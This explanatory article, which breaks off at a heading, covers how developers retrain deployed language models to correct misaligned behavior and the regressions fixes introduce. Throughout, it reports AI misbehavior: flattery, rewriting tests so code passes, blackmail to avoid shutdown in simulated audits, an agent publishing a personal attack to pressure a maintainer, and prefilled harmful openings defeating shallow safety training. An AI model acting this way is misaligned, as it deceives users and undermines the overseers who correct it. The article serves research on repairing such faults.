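# Retraining a Deployed Language Model to Correct Misaligned Behavior, and the Regressions That Quick Updates Introduce

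## How a released model is changed after launch

A large language model writes text by predicting what comes next, one fragment at a time. Developers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, keep changing their models after release. Mostly they adjust tone or add abilities. Sometimes they find that a model does something they never intended, such as flattering its users, and have to repair it. Some repairs involve no training. In corrective retraining, the developer trains the released model further, or repeats part of its training, to remove the behavior.

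### Weights, checkpoints and training

A model's behavior comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that the program combines with its input to compute a probability for every possible next token (a short word or a piece of a longer one). Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, making some continuations more probable and others less. Each habit depends on many weights that also contribute to other habits, so a developer cannot delete a fault from the weights, and training aimed at one habit can shift others.

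A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Developers need these copies to have something to return to when an update goes wrong. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a training run in which the developers collected 16 checkpoints, saved 100 steps apart, and experimented with blending them into one model. Outsiders seldom see such intermediate copies, but the makers of the open model OLMo published it at four stages, from the raw model to the finished assistant. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) used OLMo for that reason.

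Training has two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The result, called a base model, continues text but has no particular tendency to be helpful. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, mainly through two methods.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses. Suppose the prompt is "My cat chewed a lily" and an expert has written the ideal reply, "Lilies are poisonous to cats. Call a vet now." The training program adjusts the weights to make each token of that reply more probable given the prompt and the tokens before it. In symbols, it lowers −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where x is the prompt and yₜ is the t-th token of the reply.

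Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on scores for its own responses, so it needs no ideal reply. The model writes several responses, something scores them, and the training program makes the higher-scored ones more likely. If one response sends the cat's owner to the vet and scores 0.9, while another suggests waiting until morning and scores 0.2, the update moves probability from the second toward the first. RL thus raises the average score of the model's responses. Developers call such a score a reward signal and usually combine several. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with the company's written behavior rules, and whether users like the answer, and adds that the relative weighting of these signals shapes the resulting behavior.

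The order of SFT and RL matters because RL can only strengthen behavior the model already produces occasionally. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of a model learning to issue search queries. Before any SFT, every query was malformed and failed the same format check, so the reward never changed. Likewise, if a faulty model never produces the right response to some prompt, someone has to supply examples of that response before RL can reinforce it.

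A program can score an arithmetic answer, but scoring tact or honesty takes judgment, and human judgment is slow, so developers use a second model as the judge. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), people rank pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their rankings. Its predictions serve as the score. The model in training can easily game this score by learning to give answers that score higher without being better. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a post-training recipe, therefore puts RLHF last, so that gaming has the least time to do damage. It also reports that instruction-following prompts were unsuitable for this stage, because the reward model could not reliably assess answers to complicated requests.

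The judge can also be a general language model with written grading instructions. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Anthropic in which such a judge filtered about 10,000 transcripts, keeping those where the assistant turned down an unethical shortcut. Training worked less well when the researchers filtered by the reward model's score instead. They suspect that the reward model, much like Claude at the time, gave poor guidance on proper conduct in those scenarios. Because the judge selects the training data, the trained model is liable to repeat the judge's mistakes.

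SFT and RL can either adjust every weight in the model or train a low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adapter, a small trainable addition to weights that stay frozen. For example, if part of the model multiplies its input x by a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B (4,096 by 8) and A (8 by 4,096), so that the model computes (W + BA)x. W has about 16.8 million entries, while A and B together have 65,536, about 0.4 percent as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

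Developers can also influence a model's behavior without changing its weights by using a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation. The model receives these instructions as text along with the user's message. For example, *Be brief* in a system prompt will shorten answers for as long as it stays there. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that instruction tuning, a form of SFT, changes the weights, while learning from the prompt does not.

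### Misaligned behavior and how it comes to light

Misaligned behavior here means behavior that the developer did not intend, that works against users or other people, and that the model was able to avoid. A wrong answer to a sum beyond the model's ability does not count. One example that does count is flattery, which developers call sycophancy, as when a user describes a reckless business plan and the model calls it brilliant. Another is cheating on a test, as when a programmer asks for code that passes a set of checks and the model rewrites the checks. Harmful advice is the most serious of the three. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a sample user who believes that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts, and a model that agreed could make a dangerous mental state worse.

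Much misaligned behavior escapes testing before release because it is rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.01 percent of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a tester who read a thousand random messages would probably find none. Yet the company also estimated that 0.07 percent of users show such signs in a given week, which would come to about 350,000 of the 500 million weekly users it reported in April 2025. User complaints are therefore one of the main ways developers learn of faults. Some complaints become lawsuits. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites a Wall Street Journal count of at least 13 lawsuits alleging harm from OpenAI's GPT-4o model, with the caution that an association between long chats and a tragedy does not establish that the chats caused it.

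Auditors look for faults by putting the model in fictional situations that tempt it to misbehave, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and counting how often it does. Anthropic (2026) ran such simulations on its own models and those of five other developers. The results show what a model can do under pressure, but they don't measure how often it does so in ordinary use.

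Other cases are incidents, in which the behavior has already affected someone. A maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library, rejected a code change from an autonomous agent, which then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. Developers disclose some incidents themselves. OpenAI released six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behavior in September 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

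### Four repairs

A developer who has confirmed a fault can change the system prompt, roll back to an earlier version, train the current weights further, or return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat post-training with different data or rewards. These options differ widely in cost and speed, and even more in how much of the model they change.

Changing the system prompt changes the text placed before the conversation but not the model's weights. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own. xAI explained that when a user asked what the model thought, it would look up what the company or Musk had said in order to match them. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) found in xAI's public files that the company had added a line to the system prompt requiring answers to come from "independent analysis". This fix did not remove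 whatever in the weights caused the searching. It also affects only products that use the prompt, so an outside company that builds on the same model with its own instructions still gets the fault.

A rollback replaces the current weights with those of an earlier version. It undoes the update's improvements along with its faults, and it can correct a fault only if some earlier version lacks it. On June 6, 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The update was meant to improve response length, but automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. That April, OpenAI had also rolled back a scheduled personality update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, after first changing the system prompt. A rollback doesn't change the training data or rewards, so the next update can reintroduce the same fault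 unless the developer changes them.

Further training starts from the released weights, which hold everything the model has learned, good and bad, and adjusts them with examples or rewards that discourage the unwanted behavior. Any weight can change unless the developer freezes it, as with LoRA. In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 with new post-training to reduce harmful replies. On a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, OpenAI's own automated grader rated 92 percent of the new version's answers as compliant with the company's guidelines, compared with 27 percent for the August version. OpenAI picked these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so neither figure describes everyday use. OpenAI did not say whether it trained the released weights further or repeated post-training from an earlier checkpoint, and outsiders often cannot tell which of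 the two a developer has done.

To repeat post-training, a developer returns to a checkpoint from before the fault, often the base model, and reruns the later stages with something changed. Pretraining is not repeated, so whatever the base model learned there remains. OpenAI already makes its regular ChatGPT updates this way, applying SFT to a pretrained base model and then running RL on a new mix of signals. The hard part is knowing what to change. Kutasov and colleagues traced the blackmail in Anthropic's tests to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat and had no examples of the model using software tools. In tool-using scenarios, the model seems to have reverted to what pretraining had taught it about how AIs in stories behave. Repeating the same safety training would have reproduced the gap. Their experiments covered both kinds of retraining, starting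 in some cases from a released model and in others from its base model.

OpenAI combined several of these repairs to correct a harmless habit. From GPT-5.1 onward, its models increasingly used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces most of the habit to one reward signal, designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited, that signal tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins above answers to the same problem that didn't. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, but the habit also spread to conversations that did not use it. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction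 against the habit to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool. It also published a command that removes the instruction, which lets the goblins return because the habit is still in the model's weights.

### Hotfixes, regressions and faults in the serving software

A hotfix is a quick, unscheduled change that a developer makes to a deployed model or its instructions to stop a newly found problem. It can be a line in the system prompt or a short round of training. The hurry leaves less time to find regressions, which are things the old version did acceptably and the updated version does worse.

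OpenAI's October 29, 2026 version of GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, was meant to give shorter and less flattering answers. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's safety report, this version made more factual errors than the October 7 version on all six of the company's measures. Its score on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health questions, fell from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100. It still made fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model, so whether it is a step back depends on which version a user had before. OpenAI's announcement gave no comparative results for flattery, so outsiders can't tell how much it fell.

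A change to the system prompt can cause a regression without any training. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, that limited the model to 25 words between actions and 100 words in most final answers. Weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, when the company ran a broader set of tests and removed the prompt's lines one at a time, one evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for two models. Anthropic took the line out four days after adding it.

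Answers can also get worse when nobody has touched the weights or the prompt. Between the model and the user stands serving software, which sends each request to a server, runs the calculation and picks the next token from the probabilities. In Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company blames three bugs in this layer for poor answers from Claude in August and early September of that year:

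- A routing error sent some short requests to servers set up for very long documents. It affected 0.8 percent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, and 16 percent in the worst hour, after a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load.
- A faulty configuration on one type of chip gave high probability to tokens that hardly ever belong, so that a few users who wrote in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.
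- A compiler bug sometimes dropped the most probable token from consideration altogether.

Anthropic fixed all three bugs by changing or withdrawing code. Its evaluations had not detected the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and Anthropic eventually investigated because of users' reports. The last two bugs did not affect customers who used Claude through other companies' platforms. If a model misbehaves on one set of servers but the same weights behave well on others, the weights are probably not the cause.

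Faults outside a model's weights can produce output that looks thoroughly misaligned. After Grok posted Nazi references on X in July 2025, xAI attributed them to an update in code upstream of the chatbot and removed that code, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Nobody outside xAI can fully check that explanation. But developers have good reason to rule out faults in the surrounding code before retraining a model, because retraining would teach the model to compensate for the fault, and the model would then behave wrongly once engineers fixed the code.

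## What counts as fixing a behavior

After ruling out the surrounding code and retraining the model, a developer can check whether the fault is gone by rerunning the prompts that exposed it. If the model now behaves well on those prompts, the developer has achieved suppression, which is a drop in the behavior on the tested prompts, whether or not its cause remains. Removal is a drop that also holds on untested prompts and after further training.

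Suppose a chatbot praises every business plan it receives. Its developer trains it on candid replies to business plans, tests it on a hundred more plans, and gets candid replies. This result counts as suppressing the fault. If the chatbot is also candid about poems and wedding speeches, and stays candid after the developer trains it to write better code, the evidence suggests that the fault has been removed. The evidence can never be complete, because nobody can test every prompt or every kind of later training. Corrections vary in durability, meaning how well they survive later training. Researchers measure durability by training the corrected model further and counting how often the fault comes back.

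Research on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget particular data without training a new one from scratch, similarly distinguishes suppression from removal. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) uses "behavioral suppression" for cases where a model no longer produces the unwanted content under standard prompting, but the knowledge may remain in its weights and hostile prompts may bring it out. *SoK* (2025) says true removal often requires changing all of a model's weights, which is expensive and may make the model less useful. Suppression can act on the input, the model's intermediate calculations or the output.

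*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) applies a stricter test, comparing the treated model with one retrained as a reference. On a scale where 0 means the two models' predictions are identical, methods that try to restore the earlier model ended at about 0.1 on the TOFU benchmark, while methods that make the unwanted text less likely overshot and ended at 0.7 to 1.2. Developers seldom have such a reference for a misbehaving model, and may not want to match it. For example, if the model was already somewhat prone to flattery before the faulty training, they would want it to flatter less than it did then.

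### Two senses of "cause"

A fault has a cause in the training process, such as bad examples, a badly designed reward or a gap in the data. It also has a cause in the weights, which is whatever training left there that produces the behavior when the model runs. A developer can correct either cause without correcting the other.

OpenAI addressed the goblin habit by changing its training rewards and data. Those changes help only models trained afterward, so the habit stayed in the weights of existing models. They came too late for GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

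A developer can train a released model until a fault disappears but leave the reward that caused it in the training recipe. Users of that model get a repaired version, but the next model trained with the recipe learns the fault again.

A model's fault can also enter the training process when the model's own answers are used as training data. OpenAI describes a loop in which training rewarded some answers that contained creature words, the model produced more of them, and some of its answers then became SFT examples. The company found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's SFT data, and its investigation also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

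Even training that changes the weights may leave most of the cause in place. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) demonstrates this in small models that report which features an input contains. Some of them represent two features, A and B, as opposite directions on a single axis. The experimenters froze the part of the model that encodes the input and trained only the readout until it stopped reporting B. The encoding of B remained. When they restored the saved bias, a constant that the readout adds to its score, the models could again distinguish inputs with B from inputs without it. Deleting the axis would have erased both A and B. A language model's habits may not be represented this neatly, but the example shows why completely removing a fault may damage something else.

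### Three hard cases

If a model behaves well only under a new system prompt, the prompt is suppressing the fault, which returns in conversations without that prompt. This happens, for example, when someone runs OpenAI's command to remove the goblin instruction from Codex. The repair still works for people who use Codex as shipped. Whether that is enough depends on whether the developer is responsible for the product or for the model itself.

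A fault that returns after unrelated training has also not been removed. A relapse after training on the original bad examples is harder to interpret, since a model that never had the fault could learn it from the same examples. It helps to compare the speed of the relapse with how quickly a clean model learns the fault. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) shows that the two kinds of training can have very different effects. The experimenters edited a model so that it stopped producing a secret it had memorized. The probability of the secret stayed below 0.3 percent through 50 steps of training on other material. Training on the secret itself raised it above 90 percent within one to three steps, depending on which part of the model they had edited. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, had detected the secret perfectly all along.

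A model can also pass every test its developer runs and still fail on a kind of prompt that the tests left out. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas that resembled three of their test scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The first set of examples reduced misbehavior on the tests from 22 percent to 15 percent. Examples that explained the ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3 percent, and almost three times as much data reduced it to about 1 percent. Training of this kind did not reduce misalignment on broader automated audits that the researchers had held out, and they warn that it makes a model's faults harder to detect without reducing them much. Under the definitions used here, the training suppressed the behavior. A behavior is also suppressed in cases of conditional misalignment, where cues that resemble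 the faulty training data bring it back.

### Why a correction may reach only the first words

Corrections may be fragile because they change too little of each answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, proposed that ordinary safety training mostly alters the probabilities of the first few tokens, which they called shallow safety alignment. Their main example, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, began 96.1 percent of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests, but to only 2.1 percent when the researchers forced it to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". It had learned from ordinary writing that text opening with a refusal seldom goes on to give harmful instructions. Safety training can therefore produce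 good test results by teaching a model little more than an opening phrase.

The arithmetic shows what such training leaves behind. The probability of a harmful answer h to a prompt x is

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂ … hₙ | x, h₁),

where h₁ is the answer's first token. Suppose training cuts the first factor from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9. The probability of the whole answer drops from 0.45 to 0.0009. But if anything gets the model to produce h₁, the rest still follows with probability 0.9. Qi and colleagues tested this by supplying the opening of a harmful answer themselves. After five supplied tokens, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to give harmful content 42.1 percent of the time, and after 40 tokens, 57.0 percent.

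Neither SFT nor RL normally extends the correction past the opening of a response. In SFT, people don't write example responses that begin with bomb-making instructions and then refuse. In RL, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalized for what it would write after one.

Shallow alignment would also explain why later training can easily undo a correction. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 to 87.9 percent in six steps, and its predictions for the first few tokens of each answer changed most. Penalizing changes to the first five tokens during such training held the final rate to 4.6 percent, against 88.9 percent without the penalty. They also tried to deepen the alignment by training on 256 answers that start harmfully and then switch to a refusal.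 When they then supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model produced harmful content only 2.8 percent of the time, though training on harmful data could still undo the correction.

Later work supports the idea that depth depends on how a model is trained. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal state can still indicate harm far into a harmful answer, and that this signal is clearest when experimenters insert the markers that normally open an assistant's turn. Such a model may already have much of what it needs to recover and lack only the tendency to do so.

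### Testing repairs on planted faults

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, applied this idea to repairing a fault that a developer has already found. They judge a repair by immediate suppression, durability, and preserved capability, meaning that the model still does other tasks as well as before. Capability matters because a broken model can look well behaved. One method they tried, gradient ascent, trains a model to make the bad examples less probable. It cut cheating in Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, to 0.6 percent, but the model then answered only 0.7 percent of the questions in the cheating test correctly.

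To know exactly what they were repairing, He and colleagues built two model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault. The first cheats on multiple-choice questions. They trained it on 2,000 questions, 80 percent of which came with a hint at a wrong option, such as a claim that a senior researcher at MIT had given the answer as E. In the training answers, the model notices the hint partway through its reasoning and then chooses the hinted option. They trained the second on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. Training on narrow bad examples like these can produce emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehavior on unrelated subjects. When told that a user was bored, one of these models suggested expired medication.

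The cheating has an identifiable trigger, so He and colleagues could target it with 1,000 hinted questions paired with honest reasoning and the right answer. The insecure-code organism has no such trigger, so they used 500 general safety examples written by Claude Opus 4.6. On each organism they compared SFT, gradient ascent and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of RL that scores several responses to the same prompt and rewards those that beat the group's average. They also adapted the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues into a method called Prefix-SFT, which cuts off a bad answer partway and trains the model to continue with a fixed corrective sentence and a good answer.

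Their own method, Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (PEARL), adds bad openings to GRPO:

1. The faulty model answers each training prompt 50 times, and a judge keeps the answers that show the fault.
2. The model may get a short warm-up of SFT on the good examples, so that it behaves at least some of the time.
3. The training program sets up three starting points for each prompt. One is the prompt alone. The other two add the beginning of a stored bad answer, cut at a random point up to 256 tokens in for the cheating organism and up to 40 for the insecure-code one.
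4. The model writes four or eight continuations from each starting point, and the program scores only the new text. In the cheating task the right answer earns +1 and the hinted wrong answer −1, and the program discards other wrong answers.
5. The program compares each continuation with the others from the same starting point and makes the better ones more likely.

A continuation with score r gets the weight A = (r − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its group's scores. If one continuation in four recovers and the others follow the hint, the scores are 1, −1, −1 and −1, which gives μ = −0.5 and σ ≈ 0.87. The recovery gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so training strongly reinforces even a rare recovery. Groups in which every continuation scores the same provide no training signal, so the program drops them. Each continuation is compared only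 with others from the same starting point, so the easy cases, where the model already behaves, can't outweigh the hard ones.

He and colleagues ran their main tests on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They measured cheating by how often the model answered a question correctly without a hint but gave the hinted wrong answer with one. Before repair, the rate was 70.3 percent. For the insecure-code organism, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rate answers to eight open-ended questions, and it rated 29.5 percent of them misaligned. The table gives the rates after repair and after two kinds of further training, each starting from the repaired model.

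| GPT-OSS-20B | Cheating, SFT | Cheating, PEARL | Insecure code, SFT | Insecure code, PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right after repair | 5.9% | 2.0% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| After 6,000 unrelated math and coding examples | 11.1% | 4.1% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| After 2,000 of the original bad examples | 35.5% | 21.8% | 7.2% | 1.2% |

The insecure-code figures in the middle row come from separate measurements, in which models repaired with SFT started at 3.6 percent and those repaired with PEARL started at zero. PEARL's runs included the SFT warm-up for insecure code but not for cheating.

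The original GPT-OSS-20B followed hints 26.1 percent of the time before any fault was planted in it. Both repairs took the rate well below that, so they corrected a weakness the model had at release as well as the planted one. After 2,000 bad examples, the SFT-repaired model followed hints more often than the original and the PEARL-repaired model slightly less often. The gap between the repaired models right after repair was only a few questions. Each model answered about 115 of the 200 test questions correctly without a hint, so 5.9 percent is about seven questions and 2.0 percent about two, averaged over three training runs. Neither repair noticeably lowered accuracy on questions without hints, which was 57.5 percent for the original model, 57.2 for the SFT-repaired one and 58.7 for the PEARL-repaired one.

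He and colleagues call SFT fragile because, on the insecure-code organism, the SFT-repaired model's misalignment rate rose to 14.8 percent after 18,000 bad examples, while the PEARL-repaired model's reached only 1.7 percent. In their control, the original GPT-OSS-20B, which never had the fault, rose from 1.5 percent to 13.3 percent after 2,000 of the same examples and to 26.5 percent after 18,000. The SFT-repaired model ended up with about half that misalignment, so its relapse is not evidence that SFT left the fault in the weights. PEARL went further and made the model much harder to corrupt than the original.

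The researchers also tested the models on 48 questions that had played no part in training or scoring. Right after repair, the SFT version gave misaligned answers 4.7 percent of the time and the PEARL version 1.6 percent. After 18,000 bad examples, the rates were 10.4 percent for SFT and 2.0 percent for PEARL.

PEARL's correction did not always last longest. Qwen3-4B followed hints 19.8 percent of the time in its original form and 71.9 percent after being trained to cheat. SFT reduced this to 3.9 percent and PEARL to 1.6 percent. After 500 bad examples, both versions followed hints about 7.5 percent of the time, but after 2,000, the SFT version cheated much less than the PEARL version. He et al. attribute this to SFT's examples, which target the hints directly. That can't be the whole explanation, since the same examples targeted the same hints in GPT-OSS-20B, where PEARL's correction lasted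 longer.

The comparison with Prefix-SFT adds to the shallow-alignment hypothesis by showing that training on bad openings is not enough to make a correction last. Prefix-SFT trains the model to copy a recovery that someone else has written, and after 2,000 bad examples the model cheated 35.4 percent of the time, practically the same as with plain SFT. Letting the model recover on its own, and rewarding it when it succeeded, worked better. Much of the gain came from RL itself. In a comparison without the SFT warm-up, He and colleagues gave plain GRPO as many continuations per prompt as PEARL. After 18,000 insecure-code examples, the misalignment rate was 1.5 percent with GRPO and 0.1 percent with PEARL, compared with 14.8 percent with SFT.

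The measured rates depend on the judge. The SFT-repaired model's misalignment rate was 3.8 percent with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and 8.3 and 12.1 percent with two other judges. PEARL's rate was about 1 percent or lower with all three, so the ranking is more reliable than the individual numbers.

Durability tests can also mislead when the good and bad examples differ in length. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Forty safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and the second round of risky advice barely raised it, which looked like a quick and lasting repair. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round made the model misaligned again.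 A convincing durability test therefore needs good and bad examples that differ as little as possible except in the behavior they show.

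## How corrective training is done

A correction usually starts when a user or an auditor finds a bad answer. The developer gathers similar cases, looks for what in the training caused them, prepares examples of better behavior, chooses a training method, trains the model, tests the result, and repeats the process if the tests reveal problems. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an AI agent that runs this whole cycle on small open models, and explains each step.

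### Collecting failing cases

Training on the one reported answer would teach the model little beyond that answer, so A3 first has a model explain why the prompt led to the bad behavior. It treats the explanation as a hypothesis about which prompts will trigger that behavior. The agent generates 20 prompts that fit the hypothesis, measures how often the model being corrected fails on them, and uses the failure rates to decide what to try next. Each new hypothesis changes at most two things about an earlier one, such as the topic or the structure of the conversation. Ten rounds of five or six hypotheses each produce 1,000 to 1,200 prompts.

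A3 also generates 20 harmless counterparts for each hypothesis. In the main conversations of the sycophancy experiment, a user wrongly rejected a correct answer, and the model was supposed to stand by it. A model trained only on these could learn never to back down. In the harmless conversations, the model's first answer was wrong, and it was supposed to agree when the user objected. Zhang and colleagues tracked how often the model showed the fault and how often it overcorrected.

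Before any training, the agent sets aside about a tenth of the hypotheses for a final test, choosing ones that differ from the rest. On these, the corrected model, Qwen2.5-7B, was sycophantic 5.3 percent of the time. On an outside sycophancy benchmark it scored 42.0 percent, down from 68.0 before the correction. The outside benchmark may be harder, but the set-aside prompts came from the same generator as the training prompts, so they are likely to make the correction look better than it is.

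### Finding the source

If the source of a fault stays in the training recipe, the fault returns in the next model, so developers also look for that source. They can start by asking which stage of training it came from. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that most safety-relevant traits of Gemini models seem to come from pretraining and SFT together, not from later stages such as RL. The paper doesn't claim that this holds for other companies' models or for future versions of Gemini.

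If the fault came from SFT, the obvious remedy is to find the examples that taught it, delete them and retrain. Rosser and Lee, in *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect* (2026), tried this on OLMo 3. They took a 7-billion-parameter version that had not yet been through SFT, trained it on about 25,000 SFT examples, and picked seven habits to study, such as using bold type, arguing both sides of a question, and telling upset users that their feelings are valid. They then scored every training example for how much it probably contributed to each habit. One method had a language model read each example, another used a probe, and the most elaborate estimated mathematically how each example had influenced the model's answers. They deleted the top 10 or 25 percent, retrained, and compared the results with those from deleting the same number at random.

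Targeted deletion generally did no better than random deletion for six of the seven habits, the exception being refusal of harmful requests. About 0.2 percent of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet deleting 10 percent of the data didn't make the model use them any less. Training on coding problems alone also brought out most of the habits. Rosser and Lee suspect that OLMo had already learned in general how chatbots talk from chat-like data in an earlier stage, and that almost any SFT that made it act like a chatbot would also bring out the habits.

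Deletion worked when the behavior had a known source. Rosser and Lee trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 ordinary conversations, and it gave misaligned answers 18.72 percent of the time. When a language model selected 6,000 examples to delete, 5,837 of them were risky financial advice, and the misalignment rate fell to zero after retraining. Deleting 6,000 random examples lowered it only to 13.94 percent. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, leaving out the data sources that a probe had flagged cut a harmful behavior by 84 percent.

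Some of the negative results may not hold up. Rosser and Lee removed the bold markers from training examples and found that the model used bold just as often, but a commenter on their post reported a quick replication in which removing bold from the right examples did reduce bold use.

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026) describes a way to search for the source of a trait by swapping training answers instead of deleting them. The researchers studied Gemini 3 Flash's tendencies after SFT to doubt that the year is 2026, commit blackmail in a contrived test, and express distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. They trained the pretrained model on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's SFT data, once with answers written by another Gemini model and once with OLMo's original answers, which came from models outside the Gemini family. The date confusion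 and the blackmail persisted with Gemini's answers and largely went away with the original ones, so the trained model was evidently picking up these traits from whichever model had written its training answers.

The researchers then narrowed the search to the 734 of 10,000 prompts for which one of the two answers mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers on those prompts and OLMo's everywhere else produced the date confusion, and swapping the two sources removed it. Deleting those prompts from the Gemini data had almost no effect. Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 prompts that had led to role-play. Distress, however, hardly depended on which model had written the answers.

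Nobody yet knows why deletion fails in these cases. Milder examples of the behavior may remain in the data and be enough to teach it. Or the remaining answers may still fit the sort of assistant that would have the trait, so the model learns the trait from them. In either case, deleting a bad answer leaves the model's response to that prompt dependent on the rest of the data. Adding a good answer to the same prompt would train the desired response directly.

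### Deleting bad examples or rewriting them

*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) compared the two remedies on the same examples. Epifano first induced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by training it on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice mixed with 6,849 ordinary conversations. To measure the misalignment, Epifano asked the model 56 open-ended questions, 20 times each, and had a judge model score every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

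Epifano then picked some of the bad examples at random and either deleted them or had another model rewrite them. The rewriting model saw the question and the bad answer, and had to produce medically accurate advice of about the same length and tone, without merely sending the person to a doctor. Epifano left the rest of the data unchanged and trained every version for 857 steps. The table gives the percentage of coherent answers that were misaligned, averaged over three training runs.

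| Share of bad examples treated | Deleted | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| One tenth | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| One quarter | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| One half | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Deleting a quarter of the bad examples had no detectable effect across three runs, while rewriting the same quarter cut misalignment by about a third. Rewriting also reduced misalignment more than deletion did in Google's Gemma 4 12B, by 5.1 percentage points, and in a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, by 14.9 points. In a model trained to cheat at tasks, deleting a quarter of the cheating examples left its cheating score unchanged at about 63 out of 100, while replacing them with honest answers lowered it by 21 points.

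Dilution does not fully explain why rewriting bad examples works better than deleting them. Rewriting keeps the total amount of data unchanged, while deletion shrinks it, so rewriting dilutes the remaining bad examples more. But the model trained after a quarter of the bad examples were rewritten was misaligned less often than the one trained after half were deleted (19.5 percent against 26.3), even though bad examples made up more of its training data (37.5 percent against 33).

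The content of the new answers appears to matter. When Epifano had a tenth of the bad answers reworded but kept the bad advice, misalignment was 29.6 percent, no better than before. The corrections didn't have to answer the original prompts, though. Deleting a quarter of the bad examples and adding the same number of correct answers to new medical questions gave 23.1 percent, about midway between the results for deletion and rewriting. Answers written by the same model to questions about home repair, bicycles and pets worked about as well, at 21.8 percent, but did little to improve the model's medical advice. Telling the rewriting model to be especially careful and avoid harm had no measurable benefit.

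Much of what looks like correction is therefore just the effect of more good data, as Epifano concedes. The extra benefit of fixing the original prompts was statistically clear in only one of two sets of runs. This is convenient for developers, because a correction can help even when they have missed many of the bad examples. The finding is also consistent with Rosser and Lee's success in deleting risky financial advice, since they removed nearly all of it, whereas Epifano's deletions left at least half the bad advice in place.

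### Choosing an objective

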